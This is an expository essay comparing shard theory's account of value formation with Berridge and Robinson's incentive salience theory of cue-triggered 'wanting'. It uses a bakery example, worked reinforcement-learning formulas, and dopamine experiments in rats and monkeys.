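# Shards compared with incentive salience and cue-triggered wanting

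## The two ideas and the terms needed to compare them

Shard theory and the theory of incentive salience are both accounts of how past rewards come to influence present behaviour. Incentive salience is a neuroscience theory that Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, of the University of Michigan, developed in the 1990s to explain what the brain chemical dopamine does in motivation and why people with addictions crave drugs. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people intend), published shard theory in 2022 as an account of how human values form, partly to help understand AI systems that learn from reward. On both accounts, a person has many learned tendencies that stay inactive until something triggers them, and a triggered tendency may conflict with what the person would choose on reflection.

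Someone who has just finished lunch walks past a bakery, smells bread, and a minute later is at the counter buying a roll.

According to shard theory, earlier visits that ended in warm bread strengthened the thoughts and movements that led to it, and these now form a "shard", a set of learned influences on decisions that becomes active in circumstances like those in which it formed. The smell and the shopfront activate the shard, which makes going in more likely.

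According to Berridge's theory, the smell has gained a motivational pull because it has come to predict bread. He calls this pull incentive salience, or 'wanting' in quotation marks. The brain produces it anew at each encounter by combining what the person has learned about the smell with the current state of their brain and body.

Eating lunch often weakens the pull of food, as we would expect if 'wanting' depends heavily on bodily state, but it doesn't always. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes experiments in which a food cue made rats eat although they were no longer hungry, provided that they had earlier met the cue while eating in a hungry state. The bakery case is therefore realistic and consistent with Berridge's theory. It is also consistent with shard theory, since hunger may be only one of several circumstances that activate a shard, and the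 others are all present. Because the case fits both accounts, we can't use it to tell them apart, and we need more exact terms to find cases that distinguish them.

### Cues, outcomes and two kinds of learning

The smell is a cue, a stimulus that has come to predict an outcome (psychologists say "conditioned stimulus"). The outcome is the bread. Pavlovian learning is learning that a cue predicts an outcome that arrives whatever the learner does. It is named after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at signals of food. Instrumental learning is learning that an action brings the outcome. Here, the person has to push the door open and pay to get the roll.

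In daily life, we learn the two together. Each visit taught our customer that the smell goes with bread and that walking in is how to get it, so nobody could tell afterwards which lesson led to a later visit. In a laboratory, an experimenter can teach them separately. The experimenter can sound a tone and deliver food whatever the rat is doing, and on other days, without the tone, let the rat earn food by pressing a lever. If the tone later makes the rat press harder, the rat can't have learned that during lever training, because the tone was never there. This effect, called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, is a standard measure of cue-triggered 'wanting'.

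The distinction matters because the two theories start from different kinds of learning. A shard grows when reward strengthens something the learner did or thought, which is instrumental learning in a broad sense. A cue gains incentive salience because of what it predicts, even if the animal has done nothing.

Researchers use "reward" and "reinforcement" loosely. In ordinary speech, a reward can be the roll, the pleasure of eating it, or the fact that it brings the customer back. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued that reward is several processes that usually occur together. They are 'liking', the hedonic impact of the bread in the mouth; 'wanting', the pull towards it; and learning what predicts what. Berridge and Robinson put 'liking' and 'wanting' in quotation marks because these processes can steer behaviour without the person feeling anything.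 Wanting without quotation marks is the ordinary, considered desire for an outcome, based on what one expects it to be worth. The customer may 'want' the roll without wanting it in this ordinary sense, and without much liking it.

Berridge and Robinson complained in a long footnote about how the word "reinforcement" is used. The behaviourist Clark Hull used it to mean the strengthening of a habit that links a stimulus to a response, and B. F. Skinner used it to mean a rise in the rate of the response. In both senses, it applies only to a response the animal has made. Yet neuroscientists write of a "reinforced place" after putting an animal there, though no response has been strengthened. Some have taken an increase in animals' pressing for a drug as a sign of weaker reinforcement, which contradicts the definition. Writers who use the word this way tend to mean pleasure without saying so.

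Shard theory stays close to the older meaning, except that thoughts can also be strengthened. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates this with friendship. A friend smiles, and the sight activates the person's reward centre. Credit assignment then determines which of the preceding thoughts and acts to strengthen. It strengthens and generalizes thoughts such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. Over many such events, a contextual influence in favour of friendship forms.

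### Policies, cached values and prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is also a branch of computer science, and shard theory borrows much of its language from there. The learner receives inputs, takes actions, and sometimes gets a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the mapping from inputs to the probabilities of its actions. A passer-by's policy might give a 2 per cent chance of entering the shop when they can't smell bread and a 30 per cent chance when they can. Reward can directly raise that 30 per cent to 40 without the learner having to record how good bread is.

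Many learners do keep such a record. A cached value is a stored estimate of future reward that changes only through further learning. Write *V* for the cached value of the smell and *r* for the reward that the bread brings. The prediction error is the difference between what came and what the learner expected:

δ = *r* − *V*

After each visit the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the actual reward by adding αδ to *V*, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the bread is worth 1, α is 0.2 and *V* starts at 0. The first visit gives an error of 1 and raises *V* to 0.2. The second gives an error of 0.8 and raises *V* to 0.36. After ten visits *V* is about 0.89, so the bread is only slightly better than the learner expects.

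To handle events that unfold in time, the usual formula compares one moment with the next:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next moment) − *V*(this moment)

Here γ, also between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Nothing on the street predicts the smell, so *V* is near zero until the smell arrives, and then it jumps. That jump is a prediction error, even though nobody has eaten anything yet. With experience, the error moves from the bread to the smell.

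After a heavy lunch, a learner that stores a single value for the smell still has *V* at 0.89, because eating something else taught it nothing about the smell. *V* falls to about 0.75 only after the learner buys a roll, finds it worth just 0.2 on a full stomach, and corrects its estimate. By contrast, a change in bodily state can alter Berridge's 'wanting' at the next encounter with the cue, before any new learning.

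Shards are harder to classify. Past reward shaped them and they influence decisions, so they are closer to the policy than to a cached value. Pope and Turner do not regard them mainly as predictions of reward. Whether lunch weakens the bread shard without further learning therefore depends on whether signals of fullness are among the inputs that control its activation, and on how the learner's history has shaped the effect of those signals.

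Dopamine is relevant here because its activity closely resembles δ. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to regions further forward, including the nucleus accumbens, which plays a large part in motivation. Berridge and Robinson reviewed recordings by Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues, who found that in untrained monkeys these neurons fired when a palatable liquid reached the mouth. After a light had repeatedly preceded food, the neurons fired at the light and stopped responding to the food. One reading is that dopamine carries a teaching signal, much like the error in the formula. Recordings fit poorly with Roy Wise's earlier proposal, which he later withdrew, that dopamine produces pleasure. In a study of rats that pressed a lever for heroin, presumed dopamine neurons grew more active over the roughly 40 seconds before the press and less active once the drug was in. Berridge and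 Robinson instead took the firing to reflect the incentive salience of the light, meaning that the light had become attractive. They conceded that recordings could not settle whether the firing reflects learning or incentive salience, since a cue that predicts food is usually a 'wanted' cue as well, so they turned to experiments that change dopamine and measure the effect on behaviour.

### Where the two ideas came from

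For much of the twentieth century, psychologists explained motivation by drives. Hunger was an unpleasant state, the animal acted to end it, and ending it was the reward. This view makes our customer's behavior hard to explain, since lunch had already taken the hunger away.

The strongest evidence against the theory came from brain stimulation. In the 1960s experimenters placed electrodes in the hypothalamus that rats would work to switch on. When the experimenters gave the same stimulation for free, the rats started to eat, drink or mate. If hunger is simply something to escape, an electrode that creates it should be a punishment, yet the rats worked to turn it on. Berridge also lists evidence from feeding studies. Even in the experiments that got rats to work for food delivered straight to the stomach, they earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories that way. Dogs that received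 a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Rats did not eat more in a place where they had merely been hungry before, but a cue for food could make them start eating. The prospect of something attractive motivated these animals much more than relief from a deficit did.

Two psychologists turned this into a theory of incentives. In the 1970s, Dalbir Bindra proposed that a cue for reward takes on some of the reward's motivational properties, so the smell of bread attracts a person somewhat as bread does. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that the cue interacts with bodily state. Food tastes better to a hungry animal, and a cue for food should likewise attract the animal more strongly when it is hungry. Berridge calls the combination the Bindra-Toates rules, and incentive salience follows them.

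Robinson and Berridge applied the idea to addiction in 1993. They proposed that repeated drug use makes dopamine-related systems lastingly over-responsive, a change called sensitization, so that drug cues trigger increasingly strong 'wanting' while the pleasure of the drug need not grow. Their 1998 review extended the claim from drugs to reward in general. It also reported new experiments on rats that had lost up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions. The rats reacted normally to sweet and bitter tastes, and Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine is necessary for 'wanting' rewards but not for 'liking' them.

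According to CHAI, Pope and Turner's theory started instead from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs and learns from its mistakes. They wanted to explain how genes could produce people who care about their friends. Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar on the tongue, but they can hardly build one that responds to the concept of a friend, because each brain learns that concept for itself and the genome doesn't specify where in the brain it will end up. Pope and Turner proposed that crude inborn reward circuits are enough if learning then attaches decisions to the concepts that were active when the reward came.

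The overview *Shard Theory* presents the theory as a research programme on how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that people and artificial neural networks end up with. According to the overview, some of the theory's predictions can already be tested in current reinforcement learners. The theory also offers after-the-fact explanations for human habits that look mysterious if people maximize expected utility, always picking the option with the best probability-weighted result.

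Incentive salience has far more evidence behind it than shard theory. Berridge and Robinson built their theory on decades of animal experiments, many of them designed to separate its components. Pope and Turner reasoned from general premises about the brain to a mechanism, and illustrated it with plausible stories. If shards and incentive salience turn out to be much the same thing, the animal experiments would also support shard theory, but if the two differ, the same experiments may count against it.

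### Earlier comparisons

People noticed the overlap with existing science almost at once, mostly in the online forums where shard theory appeared. One reader of the original proposal thought it strikingly close to an account of the lamprey in Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. In Guyenet's account, separate regions of the fish's brain each "bid" for one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets the strongest bid through. The two accounts do resemble each other in how a brain chooses among competing influences, but this resemblance has little to do with how a smell comes to influence behaviour.

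Another reader was more critical, granting that most of the theory's claims were at least roughly true but arguing that almost none of the true ones were new. This reader also held that the new vocabulary made older research hard for alignment researchers to find and kept outsiders from contributing. The complaint about vocabulary seems fair, since someone who searches for "shard" won't find Bindra or Toates. Whether the theory also repeats their ideas is a separate question, and the reader was mainly thinking of predictive processing and models of the mind as many agents, not work on incentives.

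In the fullest check of shard theory against psychology, a recent cognitive science graduate in 2024 compared nine of its theses with what is known about conditioning, attention and conscious control. The graduate concluded that the theory is right about the role of context but leaves out top-down control. The graduate uses the word "salience" for a brain network that picks out striking stimuli, but does not discuss incentive salience in Berridge's sense. A commentator with a 23-year career in computational neuroscience agreed and further argued that shard theory is correct about simple reinforcement learners but importantly wrong about humans, who also set themselves explicit goals.

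Steven Byrnes, whose writing about learning in the brain Pope and Turner drew on, discussed part of the neuroscience that same year in a post on salt appetite and incentive learning (finding out what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state). That seems to be the closest anyone has come to the experiments that matter most here. No one appears to have published a systematic comparison of shards with incentive salience that separates the two mechanisms into their parts and checks each part against the data.

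### The points of comparison

The comparison has to begin with what the learner stores. The customer may have acquired a stronger tendency to walk in, an association between the smell and bread, or an estimate of what the bread is worth, and these would lead to different behavior once something changed. The comparison must also cover what activates the stored information. A single cue may be enough, or it may take the whole situation, including what the person is thinking about.

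The theories are probably easiest to tell apart by how they explain the strength of the smell's pull. If past reinforcement alone determined it, hunger, stress or a drug could not change it until the person had learned something new, whereas any of these could change it immediately if the pull arises afresh each time.

The two kinds of influence may also affect action differently. An influence that grew out of particular acts should favour those acts, or at least plans that lead to bread. A pull that belongs to the smell might instead add vigour to whatever the person is already doing to get food, or draw them towards the source of the smell even when they gain nothing by going there.

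The customer was already full and ate only half the roll. Why the customer bought it is a separate question from whether he or she enjoyed it or would, on reflection, approve of having bought it. An account of the pull has to explain how being drawn to something, enjoying it and approving of it can occur separately.

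## How reinforcement builds a shard

We need to know how a shard forms before we can say what the bakery customer has stored. Pope and Turner explain the process using a simpler learner, a baby who comes to value juice.

Pope and Turner assume that the brain learns from both prediction and reward, and that most of the fine wiring of the cortex is random at birth. They consider these assumptions fairly mainstream and take no position on the exact learning rule. On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that most of our cognition comes from prediction, with a little reinforcement learning on top to direct it.

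### From reflex to plan

Pope and Turner suppose that the genome builds a circuit that responds to the taste buds and the body's metabolic needs, producing a reward when a hungry baby has sugar on her tongue. At first the baby knows nothing about juice. She happens to get hold of a pouch of apple juice, sips, and the circuit fires. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the sip. After a few such events, she has a reflex that moves her arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the centre of her visual field.

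The inborn form of credit assignment is probably crude. The overview *Shard Theory* suggests a rule that strengthens every computation that ran in the last 30 seconds unless it was already running just before. This would strengthen random twitches too, but twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so they gain little over many occasions. The rule can also link behaviours into chains. If a baby's crying brings a lollipop close enough to set off her reaching reflex, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The overview notes that a fixed rule doesn't explain why adults get better at recognizing their own mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new penalty.

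A baby with only the reflex behaves the same whether or not there is a pouch behind her. This changes once prediction has given her a rudimentary world model, an internal representation of her surroundings that includes things out of sight. Suppose the model represents a pouch behind her and she happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, which gets her the juice. The reward strengthens turning round when she represents juice as being behind her. Psychologists call this stepwise building of behaviour "shaping".

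Reinforcement also produces planning. The baby's world model can already predict what a movement will bring into view, so a computation such as "if this movement will bring juice into view, make it" can lead to reward and grow stronger. Other shards form around other rewards, such as the attention of a friendly adult. A baby who kept turning from the juice to the adult and back would reach neither, and Pope and Turner expect that learning will penalize this dithering until she can settle on one plan.

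They call a shard's effect on that choice "bidding". An active juice shard raises the probability of plans that the world model predicts will end in juice, and perhaps lowers the probability of plans that won't. In their view, most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a thermostat or a bacterium is one, and shards don't have private world models. By default, a juice shard doesn't search for new ways to get juice either. It would bring a memory of drinking juice to mind only if doing so had helped to get juice before.

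Pope later added that values also affect which plans occur to us. On AXRP, he said that someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters rescuing her, but probably not of an explosion that throws her body clear. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that the plans that come to mind also reflect what we have done before and what is easy, which has little to do with values. Pope answered that what we call values differ from our other tendencies mainly in that we and the people around us endorse them. The juice story doesn't require endorsement, so it would count a mere habit as a value.

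The step from reflexes to planning is the least developed part of the account. One critic complained that it starts with a bag of crude heuristics and ends with something close to rational agents, without explaining how one becomes the other, which was the original mystery. The complaint is fair because Pope and Turner describe how learning could produce this change but offer no working model that demonstrates it.

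### Shards, subshards and context

Pope and Turner define a shard as the contextually activated computations that grew out of similar past reinforcement events. The baby's juice shard therefore includes tendencies to reach for a visible pouch, turn towards a hidden one, and favour plans that lead to juice. Each of these tendencies is a subshard. Subshards of the same shard can steer towards different futures. In a person's family shard, one subshard might favour whatever makes the family happy, while another might favour whatever makes the person's mother proud.

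Shard theory defines a "value" as any contextual influence on decisions, whether or not the person approves of it, which is much broader than the ordinary meaning. Turner suggests, for instance, that he might have a narrow value against taking COVID tests because he once tested positive and realized he would have to isolate alone.

In shard theory, "context" means the inputs that reach a given circuit in the brain, whether from the senses or from other circuits. A pouch behind the baby is part of the context of her juice shard if her world model represents it and sends that information to the shard, but even a pouch in plain view is not if no signal about it gets there. A thought can therefore activate a shard just as a sight can. This definition also makes the theory harder to test, because an experimenter can control what is in the room much more easily than what reaches a circuit.

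### A worked example with one weight

We can write the baby's first reflex as a very small policy. Let *c* be 1 when juice is in view and 0 when it isn't, and let *w* be a weight that learning can change. The probability of reaching is

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*c*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*c*))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 for zero, more for positive numbers and less for negative ones. If *w* starts at 0, the baby reaches half the time whether or not there is juice.

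A standard rule from reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, changes the weight after a reach by

Δ*w* = α · *r* · *c* · (1 − *p*)

A single reward can produce an influence on action that depends on context. Suppose the learning rate α and the reward *r* are both 1, juice is in view, and the baby reaches for it and gets it. Then Δ*w* is 1 × 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. The next time juice is in view, she reaches with probability sigmoid(0.5), about 0.62. When it isn't, *c* is 0, so the weight has no effect and the probability stays at 0.5.

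A second rewarded reach raises *w* to 0.88 and the probability to 0.71, and a third raises them to 1.17 and 0.76. The steps shrink because the baby was already likely to reach.

### Why a shard is not a prediction of reward

Turner says that past rewards shape shards, but that shards usually don't predict reward. For example, a cake shard might contain the rule "if I see cake, be more likely to eat cake", which includes no estimate of how good the cake will be. Turner was replying to a reader of the proposal he wrote with Pope, who had taken shards to be context-dependent predictions of how likely a reward is.

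In the worked example, a cached value with the same learning rate of 1 would reach 1 after the first reward and stay there, because the juice is worth 1. The weight *w* passes 1 at the third reward and keeps rising, since it only sets how strongly the policy favours reaching. If the juice stopped being rewarding, the cached value would fall to 0 after one sip. Under the simple rule above, *w* wouldn't change, because the update is multiplied by a reward of 0. Many practical algorithms avoid this by subtracting the expected reward from the actual one, so that a smaller reward than expected lowers the weight. These algorithms do predict reward, but they use the prediction to train a policy that remains separate from it.

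After Turner's reply, the reader offered an example that fits this view. In it, someone knows they won't like cake any more because surgery changed their sense of taste. Their cake shard would probably still push them to eat cake, and would fade only after they had eaten enough of it without being satisfied.

### Why the shard aims at juice

Turner also argued, in an essay in the series *Shard Theory*, that reward is not the optimization target, meaning that training a learner with reward doesn't by itself make it pursue reward. De Font Reaulx, in slides on what reinforcement learning's reward function corresponds to in humans, distinguishes two demands on reward. It should provide update signals simple enough to be innate, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve. For Turner, reward provides the updates but need not be what the agent is trying to achieve.

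Credit assignment strengthens the computations that took part in a decision. When the baby got her juice, her brain was representing a pouch and how to reach it. It wasn't representing the sugar circuit, and no computation of the form "do whatever sets off the sugar circuit" took part in the decision. The reward therefore strengthened computations about juice. If she learns years later that a wire in her brain could set off the circuit directly, her world model would predict that she would drink less juice once she had the wire, so her juice shard would bid against it. Pope and Turner think this is one reason most people don't want such a wire.

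Turner allows that some people care about reward for its own sake. When someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, credit assignment can strengthen those thoughts about reward. He expected such motives to be secondary, because a learner usually comes to care about other things before it has any concept of reward. He has since accepted that this reasoning fails for language models, which learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins.

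Critics also objected that a learner that understands the world well should earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by merely trying to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy. Turner replied that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training favours learners that go to red objects as much as learners that seek reward. Success in training therefore doesn't reveal the learner's aim, which could still be reward. Turner also confined his argument mainly to policy-gradient methods without a world model, whereas some algorithms explicitly choose actions by the total reward they predict. The human brain may use both approaches.

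One of Turner's own examples also conflicts with the idea that a pizza shard aims only at pizza. He thinks that most people, offered either pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. A shard that aimed only at pizza should lead them to choose the pizza, so Turner concludes that people are also weakly motivated by experience itself. He does not equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, and says he doesn't know how the two are related.

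### When a shard is most active

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends treating shard theory as a set of related claims to evaluate one at a time. This is good advice because some of the claims have much better support than others. Pope and Turner cite psychology and neuroscience for their assumptions about the brain, and they argue step by step that credit assignment would strengthen computations about juice. But they call the details of the baby's development speculation and say they left out hedges for brevity.

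They also claim that a shard is most active in the situations where reward strengthened it. This claim is the most important part of the theory for a comparison with incentive salience, but they support it only with introspection, everyday observation and intuitions about reinforcement learning. They mention abstract theoretical arguments but don't give them.

The one-weight learner makes the claim plausible, up to a point. If a half-hidden pouch gives *c* a value of 0.5, then after one reward the baby reaches for it with probability 0.56, which is lower than for the fully visible pouch she was rewarded with. But if an unusually large, bright pouch gives *c* a value of 2, she reaches for it with probability 0.73, although she has never had a reward in that situation. Even this tiny model responds most strongly to the strongest input, which need not be the most familiar one.

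Pope and Turner use an invented claim, that people become timid when surrounded by tall sunflowers, to show that their theory rules some things out. They reject the claim because no plausible history of reinforcement would produce such a shard. A reader objected that one could invent a suitable history, in which sunflowers stand for nature and people had learned to be timid in nature. Another reader asked for falsifiable predictions, and the reply was that the theory is best tested through its assumptions, since the right history can produce many different arrangements of values. We rarely know a person's full history of reinforcement, so an explanation that appeals to it is hard to refute.

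### The sweets aisle and the snack

Pope and Turner's explanations of everyday behaviour depend mostly on the claim about context. One of their examples is a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle so as not to be tempted. According to shard theory, seeing sweets activates the shopper's sweets shard much more strongly than thinking about them at the shop door does. While that shard is still only weakly active, shards capable of planning can bid for a route that keeps the sweets out of view. A shopper who simply maximized the satisfaction of fixed preferences over sweet food, leisure and health would decide whether to buy sweets and wouldn't mind walking past them.

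The explanation is sensible, but it also follows from any theory, including Berridge's, in which seeing sweets increases the desire for them. Pope and Turner are less confident about choices involving money. People often prefer $500 today to $505 tomorrow, but choose the $505 when both payments are about a year away. This could happen if immediate and distant opportunities activated different shards, but Pope and Turner admit that they have no satisfying account of why that would be so.

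Their other food example is what psychologists call projection bias. People choosing a snack to eat later are more likely to pick fruit if they are full now and a candy bar if they are hungry. Pope and Turner think present hunger strongly controls which food-related shards are active, and that in a full person the shards involved in deliberation outweigh those involved in craving. They disagree with the common explanation that people misjudge what they will want later, because many adults know they will crave the candy bar.

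We can add hunger to the worked example as a second input with its own weight. The sugar circuit fires only when the baby is hungry, so hunger is present at every rewarded reach, and the first reward raises both weights to 0.5. When juice is in view, she now reaches with probability 0.73 if she is hungry and 0.62 if she is full. Fullness immediately reduces the pull of the juice, without further learning. But the hungry baby also reaches with probability 0.62 when there is no juice, because one reward isn't enough to tell which of the two inputs mattered. She needs some unrewarded reaches, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights when no reward comes, before her reaching depends on juice again.

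### What is stored, and what sets its strength

The juice shard combines processes that psychologists try to keep apart. It includes a link from the sight of a pouch to a movement, and it draws on a world model that predicts what will happen and a bias towards plans with a particular outcome. Experimenters separate these, for example, by changing how attractive the food is once training is over and watching what the animal does before it can learn anything new.

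*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) raises a similar problem in machine learning. It observes that shards, as currently conceived, are networks that favour particular series of actions. A network could instead mainly process its inputs, comparing the present situation with past ones that brought reward, and then take a single action. It would contain competing interpretations of the situation rather than competing behaviours. Or its circuits might be so tightly coupled that every reward slightly shifts the probabilities of all its options, in which case it would have no separate shards.

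Suppose the baby does nothing to earn her juice. A light comes on, and then someone squirts juice into her mouth, whatever she is doing. Her world model will learn that the light predicts juice, and the reward will strengthen whatever she was doing or thinking at the time, perhaps looking at the light. It is also unclear from Pope and Turner's story whether the light itself will now attract her, or make her try harder to get juice in some other way she has learned. Psychologists have measured both effects in animals.

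Pope and Turner name several things that affect a shard's strength, including the history of reward, the resemblance between past and present contexts, and hunger, but they don't say how these combine. They give hunger two roles. In the juice story, it determines whether sugar produces a reward, which can affect behaviour only through later learning. In the snack example, it changes which shards are active now. This second role could be learned, as in the two-input version of the worked example, or the brain could have an inborn connection that strengthens the response to food cues when the body is hungry. An inborn connection could change a cue's pull the first time the body entered a new state of need, whereas a learned one would require some experience of that state.

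## How a cue comes to be 'wanted'

In Berridge's theory, hunger and other bodily states directly change the strength of a cue's pull, through brain systems that depend on dopamine. The pull fades soon after the cue has gone. The bakery customer may have associated the smell with bread for years, but is drawn to the counter only for about as long as the smell lasts.

For its first ten years, this theory was stated only in words. Two groups then put it into equations, but they disagreed about whether the learner stores 'wanting'.

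### 'Wanting' as a cached value

*A computational substrate for incentive salience* (McClure, Daw and Montague, 2003) proposed that incentive salience is expected future reward, the *V* of the prediction-error formula. In this model, dopamine carries the error δ, which corrects *V*, so that the animal learns, and also makes the animal more likely to take whatever action it is considering at that moment. McClure and colleagues saw no conflict between dopamine's roles in learning and motivation.

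They applied the model to an experiment by Satoshi Ikemoto and Jaak Panksepp, who had trained rats to run along a one-armed maze to a bottle of sugar water. Ikemoto and Panksepp then suppressed dopamine, either by inhibiting the neurons that release it or by blocking its receptors in the nucleus accumbens. The rats ran much more slowly, but when placed at the bottle, they drank as much as usual in 30 seconds.

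The simulated maze has five places, with a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The simulated rat considers a step, computes the δ it would bring, and takes the step with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(δ − *b*)))

Here *m* sets how sharply choice depends on δ, and *b* is the amount of dopamine signal that the drug removes. If *m* is 1 and a step would produce a δ of 0.5, an undrugged rat takes the step with probability 0.62. With *b* at 1, the probability drops to 0.38 even though *V* has not yet changed, and the rat takes longer to reach the sugar because it turns down more steps.

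The model also covers a slower effect of blocking dopamine. Wise and colleagues had given rats low doses of pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors. The rats ran as fast as ever at first, but slowed down during a second test day a week later, much like undrugged rats that found no food at the goal. In the model, food that arrives exactly as expected gives a δ of 0, but the drug changes this to −*b*, as if the food were slightly worse than expected. If *b* is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.2, one run lowers a *V* of 1 to 0.98, and the losses accumulate. Berridge and Robinson had informally described a "boosting" process that renews a cue's attractiveness each time the reward follows it. McClure and colleagues pointed out that it was hard to tell whether this informal version predicted the slow decline.

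This was progress, and it has a testable consequence. If 'wanting' is *V*, hunger and satiety can't alter it until the animal has encountered the reward again. A dopamine drug can change behaviour at once, because *b* acts on each choice, but the drug shifts every step the animal considers by the same amount, whatever the step leads to.

### A gain on the imminent reward

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, called this a useful first step but objected to that consequence. Peter Dayan and Bernard Balleine had earlier made the related point that Pavlovian responses change directly with hunger, which a single fixed set of learned values can't account for.

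Zhang and colleagues therefore added a factor κ (kappa), a positive number that stands for the animal's present state. It covers hunger and satiety, a drug in the blood, and also the lasting changes of sensitization. Write *W* for the 'wanting' that a cue triggers, *r* for the reward that is imminent once the cue has appeared, and *V* for cached value as before. Then

*W* = κ · *r* + γ · *V*(next moment)

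If the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary cached value. Appetite or sensitization raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it towards 0.

Suppose the customer learned about the smell while hungry, when the bread was worth 1. After lunch κ is perhaps 0.3, so the smell's pull falls to 0.3, even though the customer hasn't tasted any bread since eating. The next morning κ and the pull are both back at 1. A learner with only a cached value would lower its estimate after eating a roll on a full stomach, and the estimate would be too low when it was hungry the next morning. Zhang and colleagues describe the separation between κ and the learned value as a firewall that protects learned values from temporary states.

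Multiplication can't turn a repellent thing into an attractive one, because κ is positive. For such cases (a very salty taste becomes attractive to an animal short of salt, for instance) the model has another form, which adds:

*W* = *r* + log κ + γ · *V*(next moment)

Multiplying by a negative κ would make unpleasant things attractive, but it would also reverse their order. If three drinks are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 gives 1, 2 and 3, so the worst drink becomes the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, which keeps the least unpleasant drink on top. Zhang and colleagues think real reversals usually preserve the order in this way. If the amount added is the natural logarithm of κ, adding 4 requires a κ of about 55.

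The model also needs a separate κ for each appetite, so that hunger strengthens cues for food but not for water. It leaves open how the brain matches each state to the right cues, and how to calculate κ from hunger or from a dose of a drug. An experimenter has to infer κ from the behaviour it is meant to explain, and can choose between multiplying and adding after seeing whether the cue's value changed sign. Since some value of κ will always fit a single cue that becomes more attractive, such a result is weak evidence for the model.

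The equation has the same form as economists' quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to whatever they can have now. It could help explain the choice between $500 today and $505 tomorrow, which Pope and Turner couldn't explain to their own satisfaction. A κ of 1.1 makes the immediate $500 count as $550 and leaves tomorrow's $505 unchanged, so the $500 is preferred. When both payments are a year off, κ applies to neither, and the larger one is preferred. Zhang and colleagues didn't test choices about money, so this shows only that multiplying the value of imminent rewards could produce the pattern.

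### Two cues before the sugar

The model is easier to test when an early cue sounds, then a late cue, and then sugar arrives. Suppose the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and the animal has learned the sequence thoroughly. The late cue then has a cached value of 1, and the early cue has a cached value of 0.9 because it is one step further from the sugar.

Now give the animal a drug that raises κ to 3. For the late cue, the imminent reward is the sugar and nothing follows it, so

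*W*(late) = 3 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 3

At the early cue no sugar is imminent. What comes next is the late cue, which enters the sum at its cached value, and the drug has not touched that:

*W*(early) = 3 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The late cue's pull has tripled, while the early cue's has stayed the same. If the model had instead applied the gain to all expected reward, however distant, the early cue's pull would have risen too.

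| | Early cue | Late cue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 0.9 | 1 |
| κ = 3 on the imminent reward only | 0.9 | 3 |
| A gain of 3 on all expected reward | 2.7 | 3 |
| Cached value, before any sugar under the drug | 0.9 | 1 |

The cached values in the bottom row would eventually change. If the drug made the sugar itself worth 3, the first taste would produce an error of 2, and with a learning rate of 0.2 the late cue would rise to 1.4. The early cue wouldn't gain anything until the next round, and then it would gain only 0.07.

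All this assumes the multiplying form. The adding form, read literally, raises the value of a moment whether or not a reward is imminent, and would put the early cue at about 2.0 and the late cue at about 2.1. Zhang and colleagues use multiplication for drugs because sugar is attractive both before and after the drug is given.

### Recordings from the ventral pallidum

Amy Tindell, Berridge and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2005. They recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives the output of the nucleus accumbens and which Zhang and colleagues regard as the final common path for 'wanting'. Rats learned that an early cue was followed by a late cue and then by sugar. Some of the rats then received repeated, binge-sized doses of amphetamine, followed by a month without the drug for sensitization to develop. Afterwards, the experimenters recorded the neurons'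 responses to both cues and the sugar on two days, one with a fresh dose of amphetamine and one without.

The experimenters used the sequence to separate three things that usually coincide. The early cue is the most informative, since everything after it is expected. The late cue should be the most 'wanted' because it is closest to the sugar, and 'liking' should peak with the sugar itself. For each neuron, they converted the responses to these three events into a direction on a circle. Each event had a third of the circle, for the neurons that responded most to it. If a neuron's response to all three events rose by the same amount or in the same proportion, its direction wouldn't change, so a general rise in excitability couldn't be mistaken for a change in what the neuron responded to.

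In the untreated state, the neurons responded most to the early cue. Sensitization and a fresh dose of amphetamine each shifted the balance towards the late cue, and together they shifted it further. Responses to the sugar did not change. The response to the late cue was stronger from the first presentations in the new state, before the rats could have learned that sugar was now worth more. This is hard to reconcile with 'wanting' as a purely cached value.

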